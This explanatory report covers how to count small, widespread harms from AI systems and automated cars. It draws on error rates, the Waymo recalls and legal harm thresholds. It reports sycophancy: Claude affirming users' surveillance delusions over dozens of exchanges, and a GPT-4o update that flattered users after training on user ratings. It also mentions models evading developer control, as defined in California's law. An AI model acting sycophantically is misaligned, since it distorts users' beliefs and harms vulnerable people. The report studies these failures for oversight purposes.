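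OpenAI measured the model's errors but did not publish a rate for ordinary use. It reported that an update to GPT-5 reduced answers that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in real conversations on these subjects. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 1,000 such answers a week to 350, or from 100,000 to 35,000.

The published error rates come from tests. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI deliberately selected test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, so the error rate per answer in ordinary use should be lower. But one person may receive dozens of answers in a week, and each is another chance for an error. For both reasons, applying the 9% failure rate to the 1.2 million people in the table would not give a reliable estimate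 of how many of them ChatGPT fails each week.

What counts as an error is also partly a matter of judgement. When clinicians rated the same answers, they agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Conversations that could weaken users' judgement

Anthropic has looked more directly at what its model does to people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They searched for conversations with the potential to do one of three things:

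- distort a user's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming a delusion
- replace the user's own moral judgement with the model's
- take over personal decisions, for example by writing every message in a romance

To protect privacy, the researchers had models read the conversations. A small Claude model first removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. A larger one then rated the severity of each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

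Of the three, potential to distort beliefs was the most common at the severe level. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, which is roughly 1,100 conversations in the sample. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. That rate may not hold for another company's chatbot, because its model may behave differently and attract different users.

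"Potential" is a broad term here. The paper gives the example of a doctor, who has the power to shape a patient's beliefs and choices but usually uses it for the patient's benefit. The researchers therefore also searched for signs that a distortion had actually happened. Users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken an action that conflicted with their own values in 0.018%. In some of these, users sent a message Claude had written and later regretted it because it did not sound like them.

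These two rates come close to measuring harm, but they depend on what people happened to write. The researchers reasonably regard them as probable lower bounds, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. But false alarms would inflate the rates, and even a few would matter with events this rare. If the rating model wrongly labelled one conversation in 2,600 as severe, about half of the cases it labelled as severe belief distortion would be mistakes.

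The paper's checks do not rule this out. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and this measure counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". The initial filter missed just over 10% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential or showed a related risk factor. Claude models were also rating conversations with Claude models, which may make them more likely to accept mistakes they would make themselves, as experiments with AI judges have found.

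The average also combines subjects with very different rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. If programmers moved to another product, Claude's average rate would rise without any change in the model or in the number of people at risk.

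About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis, and both potential and actual distortion were more common in these conversations. This fits what Kempermann and colleagues found with user profiles, but it does not show that vulnerability causes the distortion, because people in a crisis also ask about different things.

Severe cases most often involved Claude agreeing too readily with what a user already believed, and seldom a single false statement. In one pattern, users described being watched or followed, and Claude confirmed each suspicion. The users took each confirmation as proof and added to the story, typically over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. One such reply might look merely tactless, but the harm compounds because the user's next message builds on Claude's last answer.

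The study examines conversations one at a time, so it cannot show whether effects build up over months. It also has no baseline. Without the AI, some of these users might have reached the same beliefs through a friend or an internet forum, and others might have met someone who disagreed with them.

A separate analysis covered conversations that users had chosen to give feedback on. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of approving ratings than average, and they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot tell whether the increase came from the model, changes in how people used it, or changes in who gave feedback. The approving ratings suggest that training on such feedback is dangerous, a problem OpenAI had already encountered.

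### An update whose parts looked harmless

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

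OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

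A simplified example shows how changes that pass tests individually can cause a failure when combined. Suppose training compares an honest answer with a flattering one, and the main signal favours the honest answer by 1 point. Three proposed changes each move the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 points with any one change and by 0.2 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 and training starts to reward flattery. Testing each change separately would reveal no problem, because the model's preference switches only when the third is added.

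OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a test that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders cannot tell whether the changes had to be combined to cause the harm or whether the user ratings caused most of it.

OpenAI also tested the combined model before release, in four ways:

- Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour gave generally good results, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
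- Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model.
- Some expert testers thought that its behaviour felt slightly wrong, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI went ahead because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

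A bigger trial would probably not have helped. People tend to like agreement, so they rate a sycophantic model too highly when asked whether they like it. The user ratings that OpenAI had added to training had the same systematic error.

Within two days of the full release, OpenAI saw from early use that something was wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A fault that reaches every user at once is at least easy to notice, and the developer can remove it for all of them together.

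Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when other measurements look good. It promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let some volunteers try models earlier, and announce even subtle updates. It concluded that no launch is small, because so many people depend on the model.

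Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the number of sycophantic answers or of people harmed. The update reached a huge number of people and could be compared with the previous version, so OpenAI could have estimated the increase in sycophantic answers by grading a sample of conversations from before and during the release. The incident is good evidence that harmless-looking changes can combine badly, but without such a count it provides no estimate of the total harm.

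### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the most complete count of the five. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 human drivers would have had. Three of Waymo's crashes caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 human drivers would have had.

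This comparison is stronger than most company statistics for several reasons. Waymo must report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. It counts every crash with an injury, whoever was at fault, and includes injuries to people outside the car. It also adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, reports an earlier version of the analysis, from when Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles.

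Waymo adjusts the human rate upwards, which favours Waymo, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. It also varies by type of crash, and is only 48% for rear-end collisions.

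Two limits are more important. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. The software also keeps changing, so some of the miles were driven by versions that no longer exist, as Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in an interview with Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo replies in its published methods that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to compare.

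### A fault in every car

The comparison with human drivers covers ordinary streets but excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed areas, a mistake that the crash record does not capture. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the regulator, reports that one car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes on 18 May.

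Those 13 events took place on only three days, the kind of clustering expected from correlated errors. All the cars ran the same software, so a single confusing construction site could mislead each of them in the same way. Waymo estimated that all 3,871 vehicles covered by the recall had the defect.

Waymo stopped driving on freeways, then updated its software so that its cars would recognise construction zones better and slow down when they might be in one. It installed the update on the whole fleet between 16 and 29 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. Passengers could take freeway trips again from late July.

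The update did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered the same construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company later recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, and at the end of November it still had no permanent fix.

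California's motor vehicle department called Waymo's driverless taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo's good average safety record is compatible with the ban. Even if each of the 11 autumn incidents had caused an injury, adding 11 crashes to Waymo's record up to June would reduce its advantage over human drivers only from 82% to 81%. A crash that injures a whole road crew also counts the same in the crash rate as one that gives a passenger a sore neck. An average over 271 million miles is therefore a poor way to detect a danger that falls mainly on construction workers, although it is the right way to estimate the overall benefit of Waymo's driving.

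Waymo had recalled its cars for an earlier fault in December 2025. Some that had stopped for a school bus moved off again while the bus still had its warning lights on or its stop arm out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A flaw in Waymo's software affects every car in the same situation, but one update can correct them all, whereas human drivers' mistakes are spread among millions of people who each learn separately.

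Neither the recall filing nor the news reports give the number of freeway miles or construction zones the cars passed without trouble, or how often human drivers also drive into closed lanes. Without these figures, the 11 incidents don't show whether Waymo's cars made this mistake more often than human drivers, or whether the June update made it rarer. It is also unclear whether the pause made travel safer overall, since some passengers presumably rode with human drivers instead.

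## How laws and company policies count small harms

California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways without requiring a set number of injuries first. The main laws on advanced AI models instead define a level of harm, and duties such as reporting apply only above it. Whether a million minor harms from one cause could reach that level depends on the size of each harm and on whether the law allows adding them together.

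The table compares two American state laws, the European Union's AI Act, a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the consumer law that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces.

| Rule | Level of harm | Single incident only? | Could minor harms add up to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property losses | Yes | Almost never |
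| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in 2025 | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | No | Only through weapons or crimes by an unsupervised model |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same as California | Yes | Almost never |
| EU "serious incident" | One death or another serious harm | No | Possibly, for breaches of rights |
| EU "systemic risk" | Significant impact on the EU market | No | Possibly |
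| OECD "AI incident" | Any harm of a listed kind | No | Yes, but one minor harm is enough |
| FTC unfairness test | Substantial injury to consumers | No | Yes |

### California and New York

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The model must also have done one of three things:

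- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Minor injuries never reach this threshold, however many there are, because the law counts only people who die or are seriously injured. Small financial losses could in principle add up to it. A million losses of $20 total only $20 million, but if a product had 800 million users, as ChatGPT did in 2025, losses of just over $1.25 per user would exceed $1 billion. Losses from an unintended error, such as a wrong tax calculation, would still fall outside the definition, because miscalculating tax is not on the list.

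If an agent acting without oversight stole the same amount from every user, its conduct would qualify. The result would then depend on whether the thefts were a "single incident", which the act does not define. A court might accept this if one flaw drained the accounts overnight, but thefts spread over two years would be much harder to fit.

In July 2025 the bill counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By September the words "scheme, or course of conduct" had been removed. The committee's September analysis lists many changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, but it does not explain this one. Another change broadened the definition by lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50.

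The September analysis also describes a danger related to accumulated harm. If hospitals and banks rely on a few models, a bug or bias in one could affect a whole sector. The enacted definition covers this only if the flaw leads to one very large incident of a listed kind.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Some incidents count even if they injure only one person, such as loss of control over a frontier model, but an ordinary wrong answer does not count, even if somebody is injured after relying on it. From 2027, the office will send the legislature a yearly report that combines information about these incidents, but it will include only those that were critical individually.

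New York's original definition of "critical harm" allowed small harms to be added together. The version signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), set the threshold at the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages. It didn't limit this to one incident, so thefts of $2 from each of 500 million people could have qualified. But the harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that, for a human, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Ordinary mistakes therefore didn't count, however much harm they did in total.

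Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement for that definition on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now follows California's definition almost word for word, including the phrase "a single incident". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

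### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of victims. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
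- serious harm to property or the environment

Because a malfunction can last for months, one could read the definition as treating a persistent fault and everything it causes as a single case. The unit of counting would then be the cause, rather than the event as in California.

The word "serious" still excludes most minor harms. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, should interpret the word. A footnote supports adding small harms together, because it makes seriousness depend on the harm's scale, scope and monetary value. But the more detailed criteria mostly concern one victim or one object. Serious harm to health means something like a hospital stay or an impaired body function. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the thing for its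 purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

Suppose a system overcharges a million customers by €1 each on purchases of €100. Each loss is only 1% of the price and leaves the purchase fully usable, so it does not meet the detailed criteria. The footnote might still support treating the combined €1 million as one serious harm, and the draft does not resolve this conflict.

Breaches of rights, by contrast, would have to be reported only if they are repeated. The Commission's draft guidance limits reporting to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights). Its examples include systematic errors, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender and a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. A recruitment system that wrongly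 rejected candidates at random would probably not have to be reported, even if it deprived just as many people of an interview.

Wide reach can also shorten the reporting deadline. Providers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but only two if it is also a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. Under the Commission's draft, a widespread infringement is reportable under this rule only if it is also a serious incident, so wide reach alone does not create a duty to report.

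Amendments to the EU's AI Act that entered into force in July 2026 left the definition of a serious incident unchanged. They postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and made the EU's AI Office responsible for supervising AI built into very large search engines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments. The office would therefore supervise Google's AI Overviews. But the duty to report serious incidents to the office applies to providers of high-risk systems, so supervision alone would not require Google to report wrong summaries.

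### Systemic risk and reach

The AI Act gives more weight to reach when it defines systemic risk, which concerns the most capable general-purpose models. A systemic risk from these models has a significant impact on the EU market "due to their reach", or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

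A small error that thousands of products inherit from one model fits much of this description, and the definition sets no numerical threshold that the error must meet. The main obstacle is that the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Weaker models also invent dates and misread forms, so these errors don't meet that requirement. A regulator could answer that advanced capabilities still create the exposure to such errors, because only the most capable models are reliable enough for people to use them for billions of tasks without checking.

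Even if accumulated errors qualify as a systemic risk, the duty to report is narrower than the duty to assess. The rule quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents. A developer might therefore have to assess the combined effect of minor errors in advance but not report them afterwards.

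The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a way to comply with the EU AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes attempts to change the beliefs of large populations, so it could cover many small effects. But it concerns strategic manipulation, and a chatbot that carelessly agrees with its users isn't acting strategically. The code's shortest reporting deadlines are for severe events. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

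### The OECD's definition of an incident

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI directly or indirectly harms health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or harms property, communities or the environment. A million small losses from one fault would be a series of events, so the definition plainly allows small harms to be added together. A separate category, the serious AI incident, requires a death or another serious harm.

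The definition is broad because it does not require anyone to report or fix anything. One minor harm is enough to meet it, so it does not distinguish a fault that costs one person €10 from a fault that costs ten million people €10 each.

The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents has an entry titled *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily*, which classifies the errors in Google's search summaries as an AI incident. The entry's AI-generated explanation says that spreading false information harms communities and people who rely on that information. The entry cites no case of anyone being misled. It also applies error rates of 9% to 15% to search results in general, although Oumi measured them on difficult test questions. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

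Counting exposure to a false statement as harm makes incidents easy to classify, but it leaves out severity, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of the damage.

### Consumer law in the United States

American consumer law has counted small harms to many people for decades. The FTC can act against unfair business practices, and under its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". Congress later wrote the main test into law. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

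In *Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC* (1988), a federal appeals court held that a pest control company had caused substantial injury even though each customer lost little in any one year. Orkin had promised customers a fixed annual fee and then raised it for about 207,000 of them. The increases brought in more than $7 million, or roughly $35 per customer over several years.

Another appeals court used the same reasoning in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010). Neovi's website let people create cheques without proving that they controlled the bank account. The court counted the time and effort victims spent recovering their money as part of the harm. California's $1 billion property threshold does not obviously include that kind of loss.

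For AI errors, the other two parts of the test may be harder to meet. A company can argue that users could have avoided the injury by checking the answer, particularly if the product carries a warning. That defence is weaker when a business runs the model in the background and its customers never see the output. The company can also point to benefits. If readers of AI search summaries would have made more mistakes without them, the FTC would struggle to call the summaries unfair. Applying the test therefore requires an estimate of how many mistakes people would make without the AI, which most public counts of AI errors lack.

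Some harms are also hard to fit into the test. The 1980 statement excludes trivial and speculative harm, and emotional distress is not usually enough. Flattering answers that slowly distort a user's judgement might fail the test on both grounds unless they lead to financial loss or damage the user's health.

The FTC's 2026 inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI could test these limits if it leads to an unfairness case about ordinary errors. The older cases involved a clear business decision, such as Orkin's fee increase. With a language model, the FTC would first have to decide which practice caused the injury. It might be the model's error rate, the decision to release the model with that rate, or a failure to correct a known fault.

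### Company safety frameworks

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm from a single incident, so developers don't have to set a threshold for accumulated minor harm, though they may.

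The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 did not count small harms, because they set thresholds for what a model could do rather than for how much harm it had done. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the thresholds concerned help with weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research. A model that crossed either threshold needed stronger safeguards, but a model could make any number of small mistakes without crossing one.

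OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm did not have to come from a single incident, so losses of $250 for each of 800 million users, or $200 billion in total, would qualify. But OpenAI applied its full system of thresholds to a risk only if the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and most accumulated minor harm is neither. If someone is measuring the total, the developer can usually correct the fault before the harm grows very large.

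Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came closest to covering accumulated harm. One threshold applied to models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of their conversations, causing harm on a severe scale. That could include effects too small to notice in one answer. But the threshold was based on a model's abilities, which a company checks by testing the model, not by adding up its effects on users.

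After the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a release. This promise is more relevant to everyday errors, but OpenAI did not publish an error rate or total at which it would block a release, so it can accept any level of minor harm it considers tolerable.

### The case for single-event thresholds

The best practical argument for a single-event threshold is that people can tell when it applies. A developer who learns that one cyberattack has seriously injured 60 people knows it must report. A threshold for accumulated harm requires estimates of exposure, error rate and severity, which can be very uncertain. Plausible assumptions about Google's AI Overviews give anything from 10 billion to 450 billion errors a year. If the law set a limit of 100 billion, Google and its critics could each choose assumptions that put the total on the side of the limit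 they wanted.

High thresholds also help regulators focus on serious incidents. The Commission calls this a "filtering function" and argues that without it, authorities could receive a stream of reports that require no action. At the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, a duty to report every fabricated fact would produce about 3.2 million reports per billion replies. Staff reading them might miss a report of an attempted biological attack.

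Causation is also easier to prove for one large event. Suppose a chatbot's vague advice raises the share of users who miss a tax deadline from 5% to 5.1%. Among a million users, 51,000 miss it, 1,000 of them because of the chatbot. Each of the 51,000 therefore has only about a 2% chance of having missed it for that reason. The test in the Commission's draft guidance is whether the harm would have occurred, or would probably have occurred, without the malfunction. None of these people could show that they would otherwise have met the deadline.

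These laws do not have to cover every harm. The duties in the amended RAISE Act apply in addition to those under other laws. Discrimination law, product liability and the FTC's powers already deal with some small, widespread harms, but few older laws require an AI developer to plan for a catastrophe.

### The case against

A single-event threshold treats equal losses differently depending on how they are divided. An agent that stole $1.1 billion in one night would exceed California's limit. Agents that stole $3 million a day for a year would take about the same amount but might never exceed it. This distinction could make sense in a law concerned only with emergencies, because the first theft might overwhelm banks and the second would not. It is harder to justify if the aim is to limit total damage, especially since the developer would have a year to stop the slower theft.

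A system that records only severe incidents can also miss the warnings that come before a disaster. Two weeks before the Patriot failure at Dhahran, the Army had enough data to predict it, but nobody had yet died from the timing error, so such a system would have had no entry for it.

Developers could report totals for small errors, which would avoid flooding regulators with a separate report for each one. Each quarter, a developer would give the number of errors of each kind and the number of uses, which a regulator could read in minutes. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, so a mechanism for quarterly reporting exists. Waymo's crash reports also show that routine reporting of less severe events can work.

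The total harm can be proved even when individual cases are hard to prove. In the tax example, a comparison with a million similar people who did not use the chatbot would show about 1,000 more missed deadlines among its users. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 300. The evidence would not entitle any particular user to compensation, but it could justify making the developer correct the advice.

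One weakness of relying on other laws is that a consumer agency or a court usually acts after somebody complains, and people rarely complain about a loss of $2 or an error they never notice. The developer is often the only party that can see the pattern, and neither state law requires it to look for one. The objection about clarity is the hardest to answer, because adding up small harms requires a unit of harm, a period and a baseline, and none of these laws or frameworks defines all three.

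## Setting a threshold for total harm

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem in the 1960s. They wanted to limit the total number of serious accidents, but engineers could analyse only one kind of failure at a time. The regulators therefore started from an acceptable total and worked backwards to a limit for each kind of failure. AI developers could do the same, although they would have to guess more of the numbers.

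### Aviation's limit of one in a billion

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on certifying large aircraft, describes how British regulators derived the limit, beginning with Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly 10% of them. The systems in a new design should therefore cause no more than one severe accident per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that at most 100 different failure conditions in those systems could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

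1/1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

Regulators assumed the number 100 "arbitrarily", according to *System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities. Without such a number, engineers could not have told whether a design met the target until they had analysed all of its systems together. If an aircraft had 200 such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause twice as many accidents as the target allows.

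Even under limits this strict, the risks add up over a large fleet. If all the aircraft of one type fly a total of 100 million hours, a failure condition at the limit is expected to occur 0.1 times, so it will probably never happen. A hundred such conditions would together cause ten accidents on average.

Less severe failures may happen more often:

| Severity | Typical effect on people on board | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
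|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

The FAA accepts ordinary industry practice as sufficient for minor failures, so manufacturers do not have to calculate anything for them, and aviation has no total for minor harm. That is easier to justify for an aircraft, where a minor failure affects at most a few hundred people, than for a model that may repeat an error to millions.

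Apart from the numbers, the rule also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The JAA guidance did not apply the calculation directly to software, because engineers cannot know how many errors remain in a finished program. Regulators instead judged how carefully the manufacturer had developed the software. An AI budget would therefore apply the calculation to software, which aviation regulators considered unsuitable for it.

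### An invented budget for an AI service

Suppose an AI service gives 100 billion answers a year, and its developer decides that it may cause at most 10 severe harms a year, such as deaths or permanent injuries. The developer lists 20 types of failure that could cause a severe harm and gives each an equal share of the limit. Each type may then cause at most one severe harm every two years, or 5 per trillion answers.

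No feasible test could show that the service meets this limit. By the rule of three, such a test would need about 600 billion trials without a failure, which is as much use as the entire service gets in six years.

But most errors do not lead to severe harm. If the service gives a wrong drug dose, the user may notice, or a pharmacist may refuse to supply it. If only one error in 10,000 leads to severe harm, the budget permits each type of error in 5 out of 100 million answers, and 60 million clean trials are enough. If the graders check every answer for all 20 types, the same 60 million trials can cover them all.

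The assumption that one error in 10,000 causes severe harm also needs evidence. To show that the ratio is no higher, someone would have to follow up about 30,000 errors and find no severe harm. If the true ratio were one in 1,000, a service with exactly the permitted error rates would cause 100 severe harms a year instead of 10. The budget makes testing feasible, but using it requires knowing what happens after an error, and most public counts of AI errors don't include that information.

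The list of 20 types may also be incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical methods assume engineers can identify in advance the ways a system may fail, which is a poor fit for models that people use for almost anything. A cautious developer could reserve part of the budget, say three of the ten harms, for types of failure that nobody has listed. The shares can also be unequal. If wrong drug doses are especially hard to prevent, they could have a larger share as long as the other types have smaller ones.

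### How shared causes upset the budget

Correlation between errors does not change the sum of the 20 shares, but it causes trouble elsewhere, starting with the safeguards.

The developer may have reached the figure of one in 10,000 by multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards. If an automatic filter misses one error in 100, users miss one in 100, and their failures are independent, they both miss the same error one time in 10,000. But if 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, such as an answer so fluent that it fools both, then under the beta-factor model both miss about one error in 925, and the service causes 108 severe harms a year. Under aviation's rule on single failures, the developer could not count the filter and the users as two safeguards without first showing that they fail independently.

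Clustering also makes the yearly count hard to interpret. If severe harms are independent and average 10 a year, about 42% of years will have more than 10, but only one year in 290 will have 20 or more. Suppose instead that each year has a 10% chance of a faulty update that causes 100 severe harms, and that nothing else goes wrong. The average is still 10, but nine years in ten will have no severe harms and one in ten will have 100. A threshold should therefore limit both the average and the chance of a very bad year.

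Related test prompts also weaken the evidence. If the 60 million trials are a million prompts in 60 variations each, they may count as only a million independent trials. A test with no errors would then show only that the error rate is below 3 in a million, which is 60 times the permitted rate.

### What the number must specify

"Ten severe harms a year" sounds precise, but it leaves several decisions open, and each can change whether a service passes.

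**Unit of exposure.** A developer who splits every long answer into ten short ones can cut the error rate per answer by up to 90% without preventing any harm. Aviation avoids this problem by measuring accidents per flight hour, because a manufacturer cannot easily inflate the number of hours flown. Miles driven are also hard to inflate, but an AI agent's calls to software tools are easy to inflate. The limit itself can be a rate or a total. Aviation's limit is a rate, so the number of accidents can rise as people fly more. Under a fixed total, a service whose use grew tenfold would have to become ten times as safe per use. A rate makes more sense if the benefits grow with use, and a total makes more sense if society can cope with only a limited amount of harm.

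A threshold for total harm also depends on the period it covers. A limit of 10 harms per calendar year allows 10 in December and another 10 in January, while a limit of 10 in any 12 consecutive months does not. Longer periods make the count more reliable, but they also make a burst of harm harder to notice when the other months are quiet.

A separate limit for each exposed group would prevent a low average risk from hiding a much higher risk to one group. Ten severe harms spread evenly among 100 million users give each user a risk of one in 10 million, but if all ten fall on the 100,000 users with a particular illness, each of those people has a risk of one in 10,000. Waymo's freeway incidents raise the same issue because they mainly endangered road crews.

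Combining different harms into a single total requires weighting each one by severity. When the weights are controversial, a developer can instead set separate limits for deaths, injuries, lost money and lost time. But with separate limits, the developer cannot determine whether a change that saves money but causes injuries is an improvement.

Total harm can be the same whether small losses are spread across many people or fall repeatedly on a few. A developer could also limit each person's losses, for example to €20 a year. That requires linking errors to individual users, which may conflict with their privacy.

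**Gross or net harm.** Gross harm is all the harm the system causes. Net harm is gross harm minus the harm people would have suffered without the system, as in Waymo's comparison with human drivers. Net harm is the better guide to whether a system should exist, but a net figure can hide who is harmed. A system that prevents 100 injuries among its users and causes 40 among bystanders prevents 60 injuries on net but leaves the bystanders worse off.

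The baseline for net harm can also move. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect when developers judge each new model only against models already available. If each release is allowed to be 5% more harmful than the last, the tenth can be 63% more harmful than the original, even though every release met the limit. Fixing the baseline at a particular date and publishing gross harm alongside net harm would reveal the increase.

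### Watching the running total

A threshold works only if somebody keeps counting after release. If the developer counts only severe harms, at 10 a year it sees fewer than one a month on average, and a doubling could go unnoticed for a long time. The smaller errors that sometimes lead to severe harm are more informative because they are much more common. The hypothetical budget permits 100,000 of them a year, or about 274 a day.

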